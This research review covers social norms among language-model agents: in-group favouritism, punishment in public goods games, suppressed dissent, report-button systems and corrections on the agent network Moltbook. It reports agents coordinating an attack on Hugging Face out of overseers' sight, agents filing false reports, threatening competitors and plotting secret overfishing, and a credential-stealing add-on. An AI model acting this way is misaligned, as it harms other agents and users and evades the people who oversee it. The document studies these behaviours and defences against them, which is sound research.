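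Once GPT-4.1 could keep points, the label alone had little effect, and most of the model's favouritism came from the ten rounds it had played. On 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, agents with a history of play also favoured strangers with their group's label. Agents mainly used the label to apply what they had seen to agents they had never met.

To test how past rounds influenced the agents, Chen replaced the real rounds in their history with invented ones. After a history of equal division, GPT-4.1 was almost impartial. After a history in which its own group favoured the other, it favoured the other group as strongly as it would otherwise have favoured its own. All fifteen OpenAI models and the three Claude models reversed in this way, which a fixed bias towards their own label would not produce.

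Chen calls this conformity to the group's observed behaviour, which resembles the conformist learning in Henrich and Boyd's model. But these tests hid the labels and used candidates the agent knew by name, so repayment could explain part of the result. When each group favours itself, the insider has usually been generous to the agent and the outsider has not. When GPT-4.1 had to choose between a stingy insider and a generous outsider, it gave the outsider more. Repayment can't be the whole explanation, though, because an agent has nothing to repay a stranger for, and GPT-4.1 still favoured its group by 5.4 points when the history showed only what the model had given, not what it had received.

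GPT-6 Astra looked impartial in live societies because its agents divided the points equally from the first round, so each saw its peers do the same. When it was shown a history of other agents' favouritism, it became about as partial as GPT-4.1. A history of only its own favouritism had almost no effect (0.2 points). Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed a similar pattern. A society of such agents might stay fair by itself but become partial after enough biased agents joined. Claude Opus 5.5 copied its group's generosity to outsiders but hardly copied the group's favouritism. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, behaved much like GPT-4.1.

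Lee calls favouritism a property of instruction-tuned models as a class, which is broader than these results support. Lee tested only small models, in a game where agents gave up nothing by being kind, and three of the most recent models in Chen's study ignored a bare label even under that condition. The size of the history effect in Chen's study depends on how the prompt is worded. For GPT-4o, it fell from 2.5 to 0.6 points when the prompt was written in plain prose. Chen therefore makes the strong claim about history only for nine of the more capable OpenAI models.

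Hiding the labels may not stop favouritism once agents know who belongs to their group. In Chen's experiments, agents with a history still favoured their group when the labels disappeared, because they remembered individual members. The favouritism fell to about zero only when the candidates also had new names.

### Reprimands, excuses and desertion

Chen also wrote continuations of the societies' histories in which members broke various expectations. In one, two members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the rest went along. Afterwards the agent rated how strongly it identified with each group. The difference between the two ratings, which could range from −6 to +6, fell to about −2.3 for GPT-4.1. With most models, agents also stopped giving points to innocent members of their own group. They mostly kept the points and did not start favouring the other group.

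If nobody then did anything, GPT-4.1's rating was still −2.1 fifteen rounds later. If the offenders apologized or returned the points, the rating recovered to −0.9, and if the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them, it reached +0.3. A reprimand worked best on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. Points followed the same order, with GPT-5.6 Terra's favouritism toward its own group at 2.3 with no repair, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after repayment and 9.3 after a reprimand.

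The reprimand is a peer sanction that shows the victim that the group still expects its members to treat each other well. Because it restores trust within the group but does nothing for outsiders, it also restores the group's preference for its own members. Chen wrote the reprimands into the history, so the experiment shows how agents respond to a reprimand but not whether a group of agents would issue one.

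The victims themselves did punish the offenders. On the stronger models, they still gave them almost none of the ten points at the end, even after a reprimand or an apology. In another continuation, a member of the group was caught cheating. On 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, its peers cut its share to nothing but treated the rest of the group as before. Nearly all agents of those models also gave up a point to disavow the cheater publicly.

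How many agents paid to disavow the cheater depended on what the rest of the group said. When the group condemned the cheater, the share of stronger-model agents that paid fell from 100 to 67 percent, perhaps because others had already delivered the message. When the group excused the cheater, only 44 percent of GPT-4.1 agents, 42 percent of GPT-4o agents and 8 percent of o3 agents paid, although excusing a cheater tended to lower agents' identification with the group. A group can therefore make its members less likely to sanction an offence by excusing it. If the victims are outsiders, they lose a protection they might have had.

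GPT-4.1, o3 and several smaller models also gave a cheater from their own group 1 to 4 points more than one from the other group. This gap could reflect the same favouritism they would show an insider who hadn't cheated, rather than a double standard about cheating.

Groups could keep their members without threats. Chen offered agents a free move to another group in societies where one group was rich, one poor and one in between. On eight of the fifteen OpenAI models no agent accepted an offer, and on six others at most 10 percent did. The agents mostly explained that their fellow members had treated them well. Agents on some of the weaker models were more likely to accept an invitation from a richer group, and 93 percent of GPT-4o agents did so. Nobody punished the agents that left. On most of the stronger models, newcomers did receive far less than established members, about 1 point compared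 with 9, but they had no record in the group and had broken no rule.

These experiments are evidence that agents imitate a preference for their own label, the central part of an exclusionary norm, but not that they enforce it. The scripted histories that created, removed or reversed the preference contained only allocations and no sanctions. A deviation test would force one agent to share equally with outsiders and measure whether its own group then gave it less. The group might well do so, since the agent would be giving them less, but the outsiders would have reason to repay it.

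Agents punish cheating and offences against fellow members. An offender that loses several points each time a former victim divides ten points would need a large initial gain to come out ahead. Punishment could therefore enforce this part of the norm, at least where the group does not excuse the offence. Loyalty to the group is not enforced, because agents can leave without a penalty.

### Punishment in mixed groups of people

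People who can punish each other sometimes also punish those who have done nothing wrong. Molenmaker, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory punishment undermines the enforcement of group cooperation*, had 144 students at Leiden University play a public goods game in groups of four, much like the one Fehr and Gächter used. A player who put 20 units in the common pool earned 8 units for each group member, including themselves, and so ended up 12 units worse off than if they had kept the 20. In half of the 40 rounds, players could also punish each other anonymously, paying 1 unit to take 3 from another player.

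Half of the groups had only psychology students or only education students. The others had two of each, and players could see who studied what.

| | Uniform groups | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions without punishment | 63.5% | 62.7% |
| Contributions with punishment | 80.1% | 67.2% |
| Increase, in percentage points | 16.6 | 4.5 |

Players in mixed groups punished as often as those in uniform groups, but their punishment did much less good. They punished students of the other subject in 20.2 percent of cases and students of their own subject in 17.7 percent. The difference was about the same for contributors and free riders, so players were harsher on outsiders even when those outsiders contributed. Molenmaker and colleagues think the players used punishment to mark the boundary between the two subgroups.

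A later experiment supports this explanation. Students who judged a mixed group from outside punished students of the other subject more often than those of their own (40.5 percent compared with 36.7). When they judged two separate groups, one for each subject, they punished both about equally often (39.5 and 39.3 percent), although they spent slightly more on punishing students of the other subject. A general dislike of those students should have appeared equally in both cases.

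The experiment shows that mixing the groups weakened enforcement, but it is less certain that discrimination itself was the reason. To deter free riding, players have to take at least 12 units more from a free rider than from a contributor. The extra punishment of dissimilar players was only about 0.14 units per punisher per round, and it fell on contributors and free riders alike, so it hardly changed what either could gain by contributing. It may matter more that players in mixed groups distinguished less between contributors and free riders in general.

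The students and Chen's agents both favoured members of their own group. The students paid to take money from dissimilar people who had contributed, whereas the agents mostly gave outsiders less. Giving less costs the giver nothing, so agents can keep doing it without anyone paying to punish.

### Reputations that make exclusion enforceable

Withholding help can be a strong sanction when agents share a public record of who deserves help. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, studied a population split into a majority group with 90 percent of the agents and a minority group with 10 percent. Agents meet at random, and one of them can give up 1 unit so that the other gains 5. Each agent has a publicly known reputation, either good or bad, based on its last decision about whether to help. The rule for judging that decision may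 take into account the recipient's reputation and whether the two agents belong to the same group.

Suppose the rule gives an agent a bad reputation for helping an outsider, and majority agents help only members of their own group who have a good reputation. A majority agent that helps a minority agent loses 1 unit and has a bad reputation until its next decision. In that time it has, on average, one chance to receive help, and nine times out of ten the potential helper belongs to the majority and refuses. It therefore loses another 4.5 units. Exclusion is then an enforced norm, and the agents that enforce it avoid losing a unit each time they refuse to help.

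The majority has more power because of the same arithmetic. If the majority never helps anyone, a minority agent that refuses to help a fellow member saves 1 unit and risks losing only the minority's help, worth 0.5 units on average, so cooperation inside the minority collapses. A majority can keep cooperating among itself when the minority does not, because its members meet each other so often. Smit and Santos checked all 65,536 combinations of judging rules and strategies for the two groups and found this asymmetry throughout. They also found that discrimination by one group is not stable if the whole of the other group ignores labels.

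In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) then let 45 majority and 5 minority agents learn by Q-learning, with help now worth 10 units to the recipient. Under a rule called stern judging, an agent earns a good reputation by helping good agents and refusing bad ones, whatever their group. The agents usually learned to cooperate under this rule, and both groups did about equally well. *Image scoring* is a simpler rule that gives an agent a good reputation for any help and a bad one for any refusal. With stern judging within groups and image scoring between them, the outcome was sometimes fair, but often only the majority received help.

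The judging rule and public reputations were built into this model, and the agents learned only when to help. Chen's agents had no public reputations and relied on logs of their own dealings, so an agent that was generous to outsiders could lose favour only with particular peers.

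## Whom language models punish in public goods games

The agents in the last section mostly showed favouritism by giving outsiders less. Agents can also pay to punish a member of their own group who gives more than the rest. *Antisocial punishment* means punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher did, and economists study it with the public goods game.

In a common version of the public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so a player who contributes a token loses 0.6 while the group as a whole gains 0.6. In a second stage, players see what the others gave and can pay 1 token to remove 3 from any of them.

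| The other three | The fourth player | Each of the three ends with | The fourth ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give 20 | Gives 20 | 32 | 32 |
| Give 20 | Gives 0 | 24 | 44 |
| Give 20, then each spends 2 on punishment | Gives 0 | 22 | 26 |
| Give 0 | Gives 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Give 0 | Gives 20 | 28 | 8 |
| Give 0, then each spends 2 on punishment | Gives 20 | 26 | −10 |

In the third row, punishment leaves the fourth player with less than the 32 tokens they would have had by contributing. The punishment in the last row is harder to explain, because each punisher pays 2 tokens and, if the contributor stops contributing, also loses the 8 tokens a round that the contributor was giving them. The punishment also isn't needed to keep contributions low, since a lone contributor already loses 12 tokens without it.

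### What people do

People usually start by contributing about half their tokens. Fehr and Gächter observed that contributions then decline without punishment, and punishment prevents this decline. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses human data as a benchmark, in which punishment raises final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, 2025) varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions with 7,100 participants. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on payoffs ranged from a 43 percent gain to a 44 percent loss.

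In a 2008 study of 16 cities, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter found that people in some cities often punished contributors, which can cancel the benefit of punishment. One explanation is that free riders who have been fined take revenge on the cooperators they suspect of fining them. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) recounts that cooperators become less willing to punish when their targets can retaliate, and that cooperation then breaks down.

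Evolutionary models suggest another explanation. In Fowler's model, where people can stay out of the joint project, only contributors punish. When theorists let every type of player punish, most antisocial punishers are loners, who stay out of the project and fine those who contribute to it. The fines stop cooperators from replacing the loners. Fowler's conclusion that punishment can enforce only norms that benefit the participants therefore depends on who can punish.

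### Fines for the most generous agent

Teo ran the game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, using 24 groups of four agents for each combination of settings. The study is mainly about level-k theory, which ranks players by how many steps of other players' reasoning they anticipate, and the punishment results are in an appendix. Positive numbers in the last two columns of the table mean that agents that contributed more were punished more.

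| Parameters (billions) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment per extra token given | The same, first round only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

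If these figures count punishment points, each of which removes 3 tokens, an agent of the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost about 1.9 tokens in fines for every extra token it contributed, on top of the usual net cost of 0.6. The largest model punished low contributors instead. Each extra token its agents contributed saved them about 0.75 in fines, slightly more than the 0.6 it cost, so contributing more left them better off. They still contributed no more than they did without punishment. This fits Teo's main finding that these models choose a level of cooperation to suit the type of game and hardly change it between rounds.

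Antisocial punishment doesn't explain why contributions fell, because they fell furthest with the 3-billion-parameter model, which punished high and low contributors alike. Teo attributes the fall to the price of the sanctions rather than the word "punishment", since calling them deductions, fees or points made no consistent difference to contributions. But the wording did change whom the agents punished, and Teo treats the antisocial pattern as a secondary observation that needs replication.

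Teo also found no sign of revenge. The punishment an agent received in one round was almost uncorrelated with the punishment it dealt in the next (correlations between −0.13 and 0.12). But the punishment prompt printed in the paper lists only what each player gave in the current round. An agent that saw nothing else could not have known that anyone had punished it, so the experiment's design may have ruled out revenge.

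The 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models showed the antisocial pattern in the first round, before any agent could be retaliating for a fine. Teo suggests that these agents reflexively target the most conspicuous contributor. A small model might also simply write a larger number for the fine when it sees a larger number for the contribution. Neither explanation fits the 7-billion-parameter model, which punished low contributors in the first round but high contributors over the game as a whole.

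### When the option to punish lowers contributions

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran nearly the same game with a wider range of small open models. The option to punish significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53 percent of an agent's tokens. In the typical model, agents bought punishment in almost every run. Models that spent more on punishment tended to have larger drops in contributions (rank correlation −0.84 across 11 models), although agents may also have punished more because others were giving less.

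Two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, never punished, and their contributions did not change. This is weaker evidence against punishment than it seems, because these models may not respond to anything. Without the option to punish, one gave all its tokens in both the first and last rounds, and the other gave half in both.

Punishment had less room to raise contributions in these groups than in human ones. Without punishment, people end up giving about 15 percent of their tokens, while five of the 11 models in the benchmark ended at 89 percent or more. When everyone gives nearly everything, anyone who is fined is a generous contributor. The benchmark measures how much agents punish but not whom they punish, so we can't tell how much of the punishment was antisocial.

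When larger models could either punish or reward each other, they chose rewards more often. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents choose in each of 15 rounds between a group with sanctions and a group without. Members of the group with sanctions could pay 1 token to take 3 from another member or to give it 1. In the human experiment the researchers copied, people punished 1.66 times for every reward. The ratio for the language models was between 0 and 0.88, and GPT-4o almost never punished.

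Four ordinary models cooperated well, contributing between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. Models trained to reason at length before answering did worse. OpenAI's o1-mini gave 5.4 tokens on average, and 69 percent of its contributions were 5 tokens or fewer. One of its agents explained that giving nothing in the group without sanctions maximized its own payoff. The evidence on reasoning is uneven, since two of the five reasoning configurations had only one run, and o3-mini on its medium setting always chose the group with sanctions.

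An audience can also affect whether agents punish. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), 64.8 percent of simulated people punished a selfish player when others could see the decision, and 48.9 percent did so in private. This resembles Willer and colleagues' finding that enforcing a norm makes people look sincere. But the simulated people had personas and a design adjusted to match human behaviour, and when agents had no personas, all of them punished.

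### Rules that agents wrote and rules that a search found

The deliberating agents in *Internal vs. External* never proposed costly peer punishment in 30 runs. Each run had six agents, all using OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. Every ten rounds, each agent could propose two amendments to the group's rules. The agents then chose which to adopt by majority vote, without debating first.

In 29 of the 30 runs, the agents adopted penalties for an authority to administer, such as automatic deductions from members who gave too little. The simulation had no such authority. It only showed the rules to the agents, who could follow them or not.

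The evolutionary search began with an empty list of rules. A language model proposed changes, and the search kept the versions that scored best in simulation. For the public goods game, it produced a rule to contribute all 10 tokens every round and another to spend 1 token punishing anyone who had given less. The second rule is a strong deterrent if all six agents follow it. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5, so each contributed token returned 0.25 to its owner. An agent that kept all 10 tokens therefore saved 7.5, but three punishers would have taken 9 from it.

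The paper attributes the difference to self-governing agents' reluctance to punish members of their own group, but the prompts may also have contributed. The search used instructions to judge candidate rules by whether they helped resist free riding and used punishment strategically, whereas the deliberating agents received only general questions about what would improve the group's results. The deliberating agents also had a good reason to avoid paying for punishment, because an overseer removed the poorest agent every ten rounds.

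The evolved rules became harmful when the experimenters multiplied the pot by 0.75 instead. If everyone gives 10 tokens, each gets back 7.5. An agent that kept its tokens would now help the group, but the rule still required punishing it, and three punishers would still be enough to deter it. On the study's measure of wealth, groups with the evolved rules scored 0.75, compared with 0.84 for groups with no rules and 0.88 for groups that wrote their own.

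Agents spent nothing on punishment in any of the 120 public goods runs, including those in which others gave little. Agents in the groups with evolved rules may have contributed to avoid punishment, or they may simply have followed the instruction to contribute 10 tokens. Removing only the punishment rule would distinguish these explanations, but the researchers did not try this.

Oddly, these agents never punished, although Bin Tareaf's agents did so constantly. The studies used different models, but their agents also chose in different ways. Teo's agents, for example, had to write a number beside every other player's name in each round, while punishment in *Internal vs. External* was one item on a list of possible actions. Agents may punish largely because someone asks them how much punishment to assign. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

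### Ignoring a dissenter without punishing it

A group can also suppress useful dissent by ignoring it, without imposing a penalty. Psychologists study this with *hidden-profile* tasks, in which the facts all members share favour the wrong option, and the right one becomes clear only when members combine what each knows privately. A meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026) found that human groups spend much more time on shared facts than on private ones.

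Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four Claude agents, which discussed a choice such as whom to hire and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option in about 85 percent of 400 episodes, and groups of the other models did so in 17 to 36 percent. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The agents could not fine or exclude each other, so fear of a sanction isn't needed to explain the failures. But the results don't show whether agents failed to mention the decisive facts or mentioned them and were overruled.

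Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, separated the two by asking each agent for a private answer as well as a public one. In their model, an agent that disagrees with the majority hides its view with probability c. If it does, it also adopts the majority's answer privately with probability a. If it speaks up, it and the agents that hear it may reconsider, which shifts opinion toward the right answer at a net rate γ. When nearly everyone is wrong, the number of agents with the right answer is multiplied each round by

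1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The correct minority grows only if c, the share of the time that agents hide their disagreement, is below γ/(γ + a). With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the limit is about 0.55. The minority then grows by 27 percent a round if c is 0.3 and shrinks by 17 percent a round if c is 0.7.

Agents hid their views less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. But when agents always had to state their private answers, only groups of GPT-4o-mini improved. The other three models tested this way had little hidden dissent to reveal, because their public and private answers already matched. Reasoning models hid their views less often than other models but more readily adopted the majority's answer in private.

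Support from one other agent may not help a model resist a wrong majority either. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models a wrong answer from a majority of their own group. The models adopted it in 16.7 percent of trials, and in 16.4 percent when one member of that group gave the right answer. In classic experiments on people, a single ally cut conformity from about 32 percent to 5.5 percent. When the ally belonged to another group, the models conformed more, in 21.4 percent of trials. Asking the models to reason first removed most of these effects.

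How to protect dissent depends on whether dissenters are ignored or punished. An ignored agent can repeat its point next round and lose nothing, so the group needs a procedure that makes its members consider minority evidence. If the others punish dissent, a rational agent would stay silent even under such a procedure, unless it were also shielded from the penalty.

### Agents that report wrongdoing or refuse to take part

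No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether AI agents retaliate against a member that reports wrongdoing or refuses to join a harmful plan. The closest evidence comes from the verification game, where agents showed no clear retaliation against partners that refused to waive the rule. But those partners were following their instructions and did not report anyone.

A real incident in the summer of 2026 offers little more evidence. OpenAI agents under test used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Soffer and colleagues describe strong pressure among the agents to conform to the group's emerging norms. But according to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an online explainer, investigators found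 no evidence that any of about 1,200 agents tried to warn a human. They therefore had no informer whose treatment they could study.

Some designers already plan for retaliation. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) gives arguments for and against letting agents report wrongdoing, and calls for safeguards, including checks against false reports. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes a scheme in which an agent reports its fellow colluders to a system manager and pays a deposit, which it loses if the report proves false. The colluders could punish the informer by all abandoning the plan, which would make the report look false. To discourage this, the scheme gives the informer the deposits of those that withdraw. Even successful retaliation would end the collusion, as an outsider would want.

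Researchers could test this directly by copying a running group, as Tran and Yu copied markets, and making one agent in the copy report the plan or refuse its part. They would then measure whether the other agents fine it, reject its work or shut it out, and whether it ends up worse off than in the original group. In another copy, the same agent would drop out because of a technical fault, to show whether the group was reacting to the report or just to losing a worker.

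## Reporting and correcting peers on shared platforms

On a platform with a report button, an agent can punish another with a single message, and the platform may respond by removing the target. The reporting agent gives up almost nothing, so it hardly matters who takes on the burden of punishing. But this also makes it easy to report a competitor that has broken no rule. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied how often agents would make such reports and how a platform could prevent them.

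### Three competitions with a report button

In the first of their three simulations, 16 to 64 agents each advertise a product on social media, and in every round 64 simulated users vote for the post they like best. In the second, pairs of chatbots answer the same request, and five simulated users pick the better answer. In the third, 4 to 20 agents fish in a shared lake that can run out of fish. Most runs last 15 rounds.

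Ye and Steinhardt chose the rules, adapting them from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for responsible fishing. They listed the rules in every agent's instructions and asked each agent to report violations. At first, the platform removed any reported agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the run.

Half of the agents in each simulation were "good" and half were "bad". The researchers created some of the bad agents by training a model on bad advice and insecure code, which are unrelated to advertising, chatbot contests or fishing. Earlier research had found that such narrow training makes models misbehave on unrelated tasks. Other bad agents had ordinary training but were prompted to win at all costs. Some of these prompts also suggested, indirectly or explicitly, using reports to remove competitors.

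### Who filed false reports

The agents trained on bad advice and insecure code broke the rules more often than the good agents did. In the advertising and chatbot simulations, a much larger share of their reports was also false, meaning that a separate judge model had not flagged the target. One advertising agent reported a competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Its training data contained nothing about reports. False reports became more common when the researchers doubled the bad training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples. Agents built on another model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, behaved much the same way.

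The prompt may have encouraged the chatbots to misuse reports, because it told every agent to think about improving its position on the leaderboard and about whether its last opponent had broken a rule. But the good agents received the same prompt and were less likely to misuse them.

In both simulations, the platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Following the rules barely lowered an agent's risk of removal, so the reports gave it little reason to comply. Unlike antisocial punishment in public goods games, these attacks benefit the attacker. If 16 advertisers share 64 votes equally, each gets 4. When one is removed, the other 15 get about 4.27 each, whether or not that advertiser was honest.

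The fishing agents with the same bad training filed mostly accurate reports, and the platform removed bad agents faster than good ones. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest. The lake starts with 3,000 fish and can replace at most 225 a round, or about 11 for each of 20 agents. An agent that catches the maximum of 100 takes as much as nine careful agents. If all 20 caught 100, the lake would have 1,200 fish after one round and none after the next. Even a selfish agent therefore has good reason to report agents that overfish.

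Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because a selfish agent would also gain a little by getting careful fishers removed. Agents whose prompt told them to win at all costs did report indiscriminately, and most of the fleet was gone within three rounds. Agents in the lake could also see each other's catches, which may have made real violations easier to spot. A larger number of violators doesn't explain the accuracy, because the judge flagged 55 percent of fishing agents and 56 percent of chatbots in the transcripts the researchers checked.

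In rare cases, bad agents used private messages to threaten competitors or to recruit others to report them. Some fishing agents proposed overfishing in secret, and some used the threat of a report as leverage. An agent that combined the two could threaten to report anyone who refused to overfish. A platform that acted on every report would then enforce the harmful norm for that agent.

### Giving each reporter a track record

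The simplest safeguard against false reports is to check reports before acting on them. Ye and Steinhardt had a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, compare the target's last three rounds of actions with the rules, and removed the target only if the violation was clear. But every report then requires a check, and an agent whose report fails can try again without penalty. Ye and Steinhardt also tried removing any agent whose report failed the check. This deters abuse but punishes an honest mistake as harshly as a campaign of false accusations.

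Their next system keeps a reliability score for each agent:

R = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that the platform's checks confirmed, and f is the number they rejected. A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. When an agent reports another, the platform adds the reporter's score to the target's suspicion total. Once that total reaches 2/3, the platform checks the target, updates the record of every agent that reported it and resets the total. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, while an agent with a poor record needs others to report the same target or has to report it again itself.

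An agent can cheat this system by mixing true reports with false ones. The final version therefore makes each false report count for more than the last. The first counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9, which gives

R = (2 + v) / [3 + v + 3f(f + 1)/2]

The table follows an agent that files two true reports for every false one. We assume that the platform checks every report and judges it correctly.

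| Reports so far | Simple score | Score with escalating penalties |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 true | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 true, 1 false | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 true, 1 false | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 true, 2 false | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 6 true, 2 false | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 6 true, 3 false | 0.67 | 0.30 |

Under the simple score, the agent can continue like this forever without falling below the starting value. With escalating penalties, it needs six true reports to make up for the first false one and another 12 to make up for the second. An agent that files 300 reports and keeps its score at or above 2/3 can include 100 false ones under the simple score but only 9 under the escalating one.

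At the same rate of removing violators, the best system removed compliant agents about half as often as the original one. The next table uses a broader measure that covers the whole run. A value of 1 means the system did no better than removing agents at random, and 2 means roughly that violators were twice as likely to be removed as compliant agents. The bad agents here are those trained on bad advice and insecure code.

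| System | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove agents that file false reports | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Simple reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Score with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Small differences in this table mean little, because each result averages eight repetitions. When the researchers ran the escalating system in the advertising simulation with four repetitions, it scored 3.40 instead of 2.76. But the escalating system beat the original in all 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent, beat checking alone in ten, and needed less checking than the check-everything system in eight.

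Removing agents for false reports worked best in all three simulations when prompts explicitly told the bad agents to abuse the button. These agents filed so many false reports that they were easy to identify. The same system did worse than chance among the chatbots in the table. Ye and Steinhardt therefore recommend that designers use escalating penalties if they don't know what kind of bad agent to expect.

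### Whose rule the score protects

The reliability score measures how often an agent agrees with the judge. If an honest agent reports two real violations and the judge misses both, the agent's score drops from 0.67 to 0.17, and the platform will mostly ignore its next warning. Such misses are likely. Ye and Steinhardt evaluated the results with a larger model, GPT-5 mini, that could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and it still overlooked 20 to 24 percent of the violators that a stronger model found.

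The formula also works the same way whatever the rule is for. If a marketplace forbade sellers to undercut each other, a seller that reported every discount would build up an excellent record. The same system could penalize sellers for colluding or for refusing to collude, depending on the rule. Checking reports protects compliant agents by moving power from their peers to whoever writes the rules and chooses the judge. Outsiders are therefore safer only if that party considers their interests.

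Ye and Steinhardt's mathematical analysis covers one reporter at a time, and they leave coordinated attacks and changing populations to future research. On an open platform, an operator could replace a discredited agent with a new one that starts again at 0.67.

### What agents object to on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. People register their agents, many of which run on the OpenClaw software, and the agents post, comment and vote. This lets researchers observe what agents correct each other for when no experimenter has given them rules to enforce.

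Some corrections clearly protect people. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces a post in which an agent warned that one of 286 add-on programs for agents, disguised as a weather tool, stole login credentials. The agent asked for programs to be signed and for other agents to publish security scans. These measures would mainly benefit the owners whose credentials were at risk.

In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) looked for such warnings in an archive of 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. They searched the posts for instructional words, such as "run", "must" or "how to", and found them in 18.4 percent. They then sorted the comments by keyword into endorsements, hostile replies, norm enforcement and everything else. A comment counted as norm enforcement if it contained a caution such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this".

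Most comments were not endorsements, warnings or hostile replies, and endorsements were more common than warnings. But warnings made up a larger share of comments on posts with instructions than on other posts, and hostile replies were rare on both. The researchers see this as agents regulating risky behaviour without human oversight. It is some evidence of agents criticising each other in ways that benefit people, since an agent that follows a dangerous instruction may harm its owner.

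However, the method doesn't distinguish dangerous instructions from harmless ones, because a recipe also contains "steps" and "how to". The difference is also small. In a follow-up on the same archive, *Emergent decentralized regulation in a purely synthetic society* (2026), Manik and Wang estimated that the odds of a corrective reply rise by about 14 percent for each standard deviation of instructional language. If 10 percent of replies to a post with an average amount of such language were corrective, the share would be about 11 percent for a post one standard deviation above average. The warnings also don't have to come from a norm that the agents share. Developers train many language models to caution against unsafe actions, so an agent might post the same warning even if no other agent ever did.

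Agents also object to things that mainly bother other agents. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracks 148,000 agents through the site's first month, when posts creating or trading a digital token called mbc-20 flooded the site. On 9 February, these posts made up 96 percent of all new posts. In communities devoted to other subjects, the researchers found 886 posts discussing the flood, of which 305 were complaints. One agent wrote that "my feed is 90% JSON blobs", referring to the code in the token posts. Among the communities that discussed the tokens, complaints appeared in 21 of the 30 that had received token posts and 30 of the 60 that had not.

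### Whether a correction changes anything

Feng and colleagues call these complaints active enforcement of norms, while *Form Without Function* (2026) finds no evidence that Moltbook agents enforce community norms and notes that they rarely downvote posts. The two disagree partly about what counts as enforcement. Agents do object to each other's posts, but an objection removes the incentive to break a norm only if the agent that broke it loses something as a result.

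Most authors never receive criticism. Manik and Wang's archive has so few comments that at least 85 percent of its posts can't have received any. Authors who do receive criticism seldom answer it. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, compared five Moltbook communities with similar ones on Reddit, using mostly Reddit comments written before chatbots were common. After a reply challenged a comment, the comment's author returned to the discussion in 40.9 percent of cases on Reddit and 1.2 percent on Moltbook.

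Zhang and colleagues used keywords to identify challenges. A language model that checked the results judged only 22 percent of the Moltbook matches to be real challenges, compared with 66 percent on Reddit. Correcting for these errors narrows the gap but leaves it large. The low figure is also a reason for caution about other keyword studies of Moltbook, including Manik and Wang's, although they used different keywords.

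Manik and Wang's follow-up tested whether corrections had any effect. In 32 discussions, the comments typically contained less instructional language in the 12 hours after the first correction than in the 12 hours before. But the researchers had selected discussions that already contained such language, so some decline was likely anyway. Across all the discussions they could compare, the typical change was close to zero. Corrected agents used slightly less instructional language in their next contributions, but chance could explain the difference. The archive doesn't show whether any agent carried out an instruction, so a warning might have protected its readers without changing the author's behaviour.

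Other evidence on whether feedback affects Moltbook agents is mixed. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that agents largely ignored feedback and barely adapted to those they interacted with. Feng and colleagues report that after their most popular post, 71 percent of agents wrote posts that matched their self-descriptions less closely than before. They see this as a response to reward, but the match also weakened with time on the site, so popularity may not have been the cause.

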